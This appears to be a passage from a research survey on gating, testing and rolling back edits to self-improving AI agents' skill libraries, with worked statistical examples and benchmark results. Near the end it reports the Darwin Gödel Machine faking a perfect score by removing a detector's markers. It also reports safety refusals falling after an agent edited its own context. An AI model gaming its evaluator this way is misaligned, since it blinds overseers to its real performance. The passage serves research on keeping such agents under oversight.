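Suppose the current library solves two past failures and fails three past successes. An edited version that solves eight and fails five has a net gain of 6 − 2 = 4, but the gate rejects it because it fails more past successes than the current library does. A version that solves five and fails three has a net gain of 3 and passes. The second condition limits only how many past successes fail, not which ones, so an edit can break one old ability if it restores another.

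On the medical benchmark MedAgentBench, the full system raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 40.6% to 88.8%. Without the limit on regressions, it reached 81.8%. Applying every edit without a gate gave 63.5% with four proposals at a time and 40.1% with one, no better than having no skills. When Moll and colleagues ran the tests but ignored the results in choosing edits, the score was 67.2% or 70.8%, depending on how they chose. The benefit therefore came from acting on the results, not from the additional computing. These comparisons cover one model on one benchmark, and none of the scores measures resistance to attacks.

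The tests took 411 model calls per batch, and training needed about 3.7 times as many calls as the simplest memory methods. A sample of 36 tasks can also miss small losses. If an edit breaks 2% of old tasks at random, there is about a 70% chance (0.98¹⁸) that a test of 18 past successes will include none of the broken ones. Ten such edits would leave the agent with about 82% of its old abilities. Keeping a fixed set of important tasks and comparing every version with both the original and its predecessor would make these gradual losses easier to notice.

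The results of a test can also vary by chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. An edit that makes no difference has nearly a 50% chance of scoring higher than the current version, and SkillOpt's rule would then accept it. *SAGE* treats the decision as a statistical test for this reason. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSpec*, repeat the comparison instead. In each repetition k, the net gain g⁽ᵏ⁾ is the number of tasks that improved minus the number that got worse, and an edit has to satisfy

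Σ g⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ G_pool and min g⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ G_min

If the gains must total at least 3, with no repetition below 0, then gains of 4, 1 and −1 fail because the last is negative, even though they total 4. Gains of 2, 1 and 0 pass. Performance on individual tasks can still get worse, and repeating the same tasks doesn't help if they are a poor sample of the agent's work.

Repeating comparisons also takes many runs. With 100 validation tasks and four proposed edits, testing all four and the current skill takes 500 runs. Comparing each of the two best edits with the current skill two more times adds 800. SkillSpec beat SkillOpt by an average of 6.53 percentage points across four models, but this difference includes the effect of a second stage that reorganises the skill, so it doesn't measure the gate alone. As an example of what such research costs, *VeriSkill* (2026), which develops skills for checking programs,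 reports spending about $15,000 on model calls for its complete evaluation.

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a less compute-intensive gate that relies on stored runs. Each skill has a checklist of observable behaviour, such as required steps and forbidden actions. The checklist may be too lenient if a run satisfies it but the task fails, or too strict if a run violates it but the task succeeds. A revision must keep the skill's protected purpose and predict the outcomes of stored runs at least as well as the old version on each of three measures: overall disagreement, the share of successful runs it rejects, and accuracy averaged over successes and failures.

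Suppose there are six successful runs and four failed ones. The old checklist accepts five of the successes and two of the failures, so it makes three errors. A stricter checklist accepts four successes and no failures, so it makes two. The gate still rejects the stricter checklist because that checklist rejects two successful runs, one more than the old one did.

The full system completed 95.3% of tasks in a simulated household, compared with 75.0% without this gate. The ungated version made 46 revisions, nine of which did worse on at least one measure, while the gated version made 10. The 20-point difference is surprisingly large for nine bad revisions. The agent's weights were also changing during training, and the comparison includes only one result for each version, so chance may have contributed.

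This gate tests the checklist against old runs but doesn't run the agent with the revised instructions, so a revision whose checklist predicts the results of those runs well can still cause new mistakes. New skills can also bypass the gate, because Skill-V makes them available immediately and adds their checklists later.

### When a revised skill breaks a combination

All these gates depend on which tasks they include. Suppose the office assistant's audit skill produces a table that marks each expense claim "within limit", "over limit" or "no receipt", and the payment skill pays every claim marked "within limit". The agent then revises the audit skill so that the table covers only spending limits and a separate list below it shows missing receipts.

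The audit skill's own test checks whether the report includes every problem in each of 20 past audits. The old version passes 17, and the new one passes the same 17 and two more. Any of the three gates could accept this revision. But a taxi claim without a receipt now appears in the table as "within limit", and the payment skill doesn't read the list below it. On 10 tasks that require an audit followed by payment, the assistant now gets six right, down from nine.

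GRASP's rule would reject the revision if its sample included those combined tasks. *RoboRSI* (2026), a system for robots, builds this check into its procedure. It puts a revised skill in an isolated copy of the library, runs the skill's own test in a simulator and then repeats the complete task. The revision must succeed from at least two specified starting conditions. *R² Flow* (2026) also makes some decisions about pairs of skills.

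With 30 skills, the audit skill belongs to 58 ordered pairs. If the assistant's records list only four other skills used with it, an engineer can start with those. A check at payment could still block the taxi claim, but it wouldn't repair the audit skill. After any repair, the engineer should rerun both the single and the combined tests, because retraining a soft prompt to work in a pair often ruined it for use alone.

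The same tests are useful after a change to the model or a tool's interface, as well as to a skill. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes test cases that run again after any of these changes. They check the agent's steps as well as its results, for example whether it read the database before it allocated anything. They take the expected values from current data. Skill files are often a poor starting point for such tests. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that many describe a procedure without specifying how to check the result or handle a failure. It calls for tests of safety, retrieval and cost as well as task success.

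### Locks, old versions and approval

Some files, such as the personality file and safety rules, may be too important to leave to a gate, and a harness can make them read-only. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) proposes skills with a manifest that contains unchangeable constraints, which the software checks before loading the skill. SkillSpec locks the accepted version of a skill and makes further changes only to a copy. Neither result shows how much a lock by itself reduces drift in an agent's values.

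Shao and colleagues' memory experiment suggests that locking part of an agent does not always preserve its behavior. Nothing in the experiment could change the model's weights, yet refusals fell by 45 points after the agent added text to its context. A read-only personality file would share the context with memories and skills, so changes to those could weaken the file's effect on the model even though its wording stayed the same.

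Rolling back a bad edit is easier with a record of why the system made it. GRASP records which failure prompted each skill, which test score justified it and which skill it replaced. *VisualEvolve* (2026) stores the changes to each skill along with the validation results. *SkillVine* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested branching off from old versions instead of always editing the latest one. Branching gave the best results in nine of ten combinations of benchmark and model. This is evidence that old versions help a search for better skills, but it doesn't measure how well rollback repairs harm. Somebody has to notice the harm before rolling back, and restoring the audit skill won't return money the assistant has already paid. In the refund case, an engineer would also have to find any later memories that built on the first one.

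Human approval has even less evidence behind it. *Skilldex* (2026) proposes that a person should approve new capabilities before the agent starts a task. A gate could make the workload manageable by leaving 10 revisions to read instead of 46. But a reviewer can't see an edit's effects by reading its text. In the banking experiment, most reviewers would probably have approved "Check recent transactions before acting" because it looks like a careful improvement.

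The evaluator also needs protection. The Darwin Gödel Machine got a false perfect score by removing the markers that a detector relied on. GRASP scores its medical tasks against fixed answers and the state of the server, and it keeps the final test tasks out of training. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) instead uses a separate verifier that develops alongside the skill and doesn't need correct answers, which makes it more practical for work without an answer key. But because the verifier keeps changing, engineers have no fixed standard for comparing early versions with later ones.

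An evaluator that the agent can't edit may still be wrong. Before their experiment, Li and Zhu examined the 16 official checks for the banking tasks and found four that didn't work. One accepted every answer, and one accepted a payment of the right amount to the wrong person. The other two could pass because of a record that existed before the agent acted.
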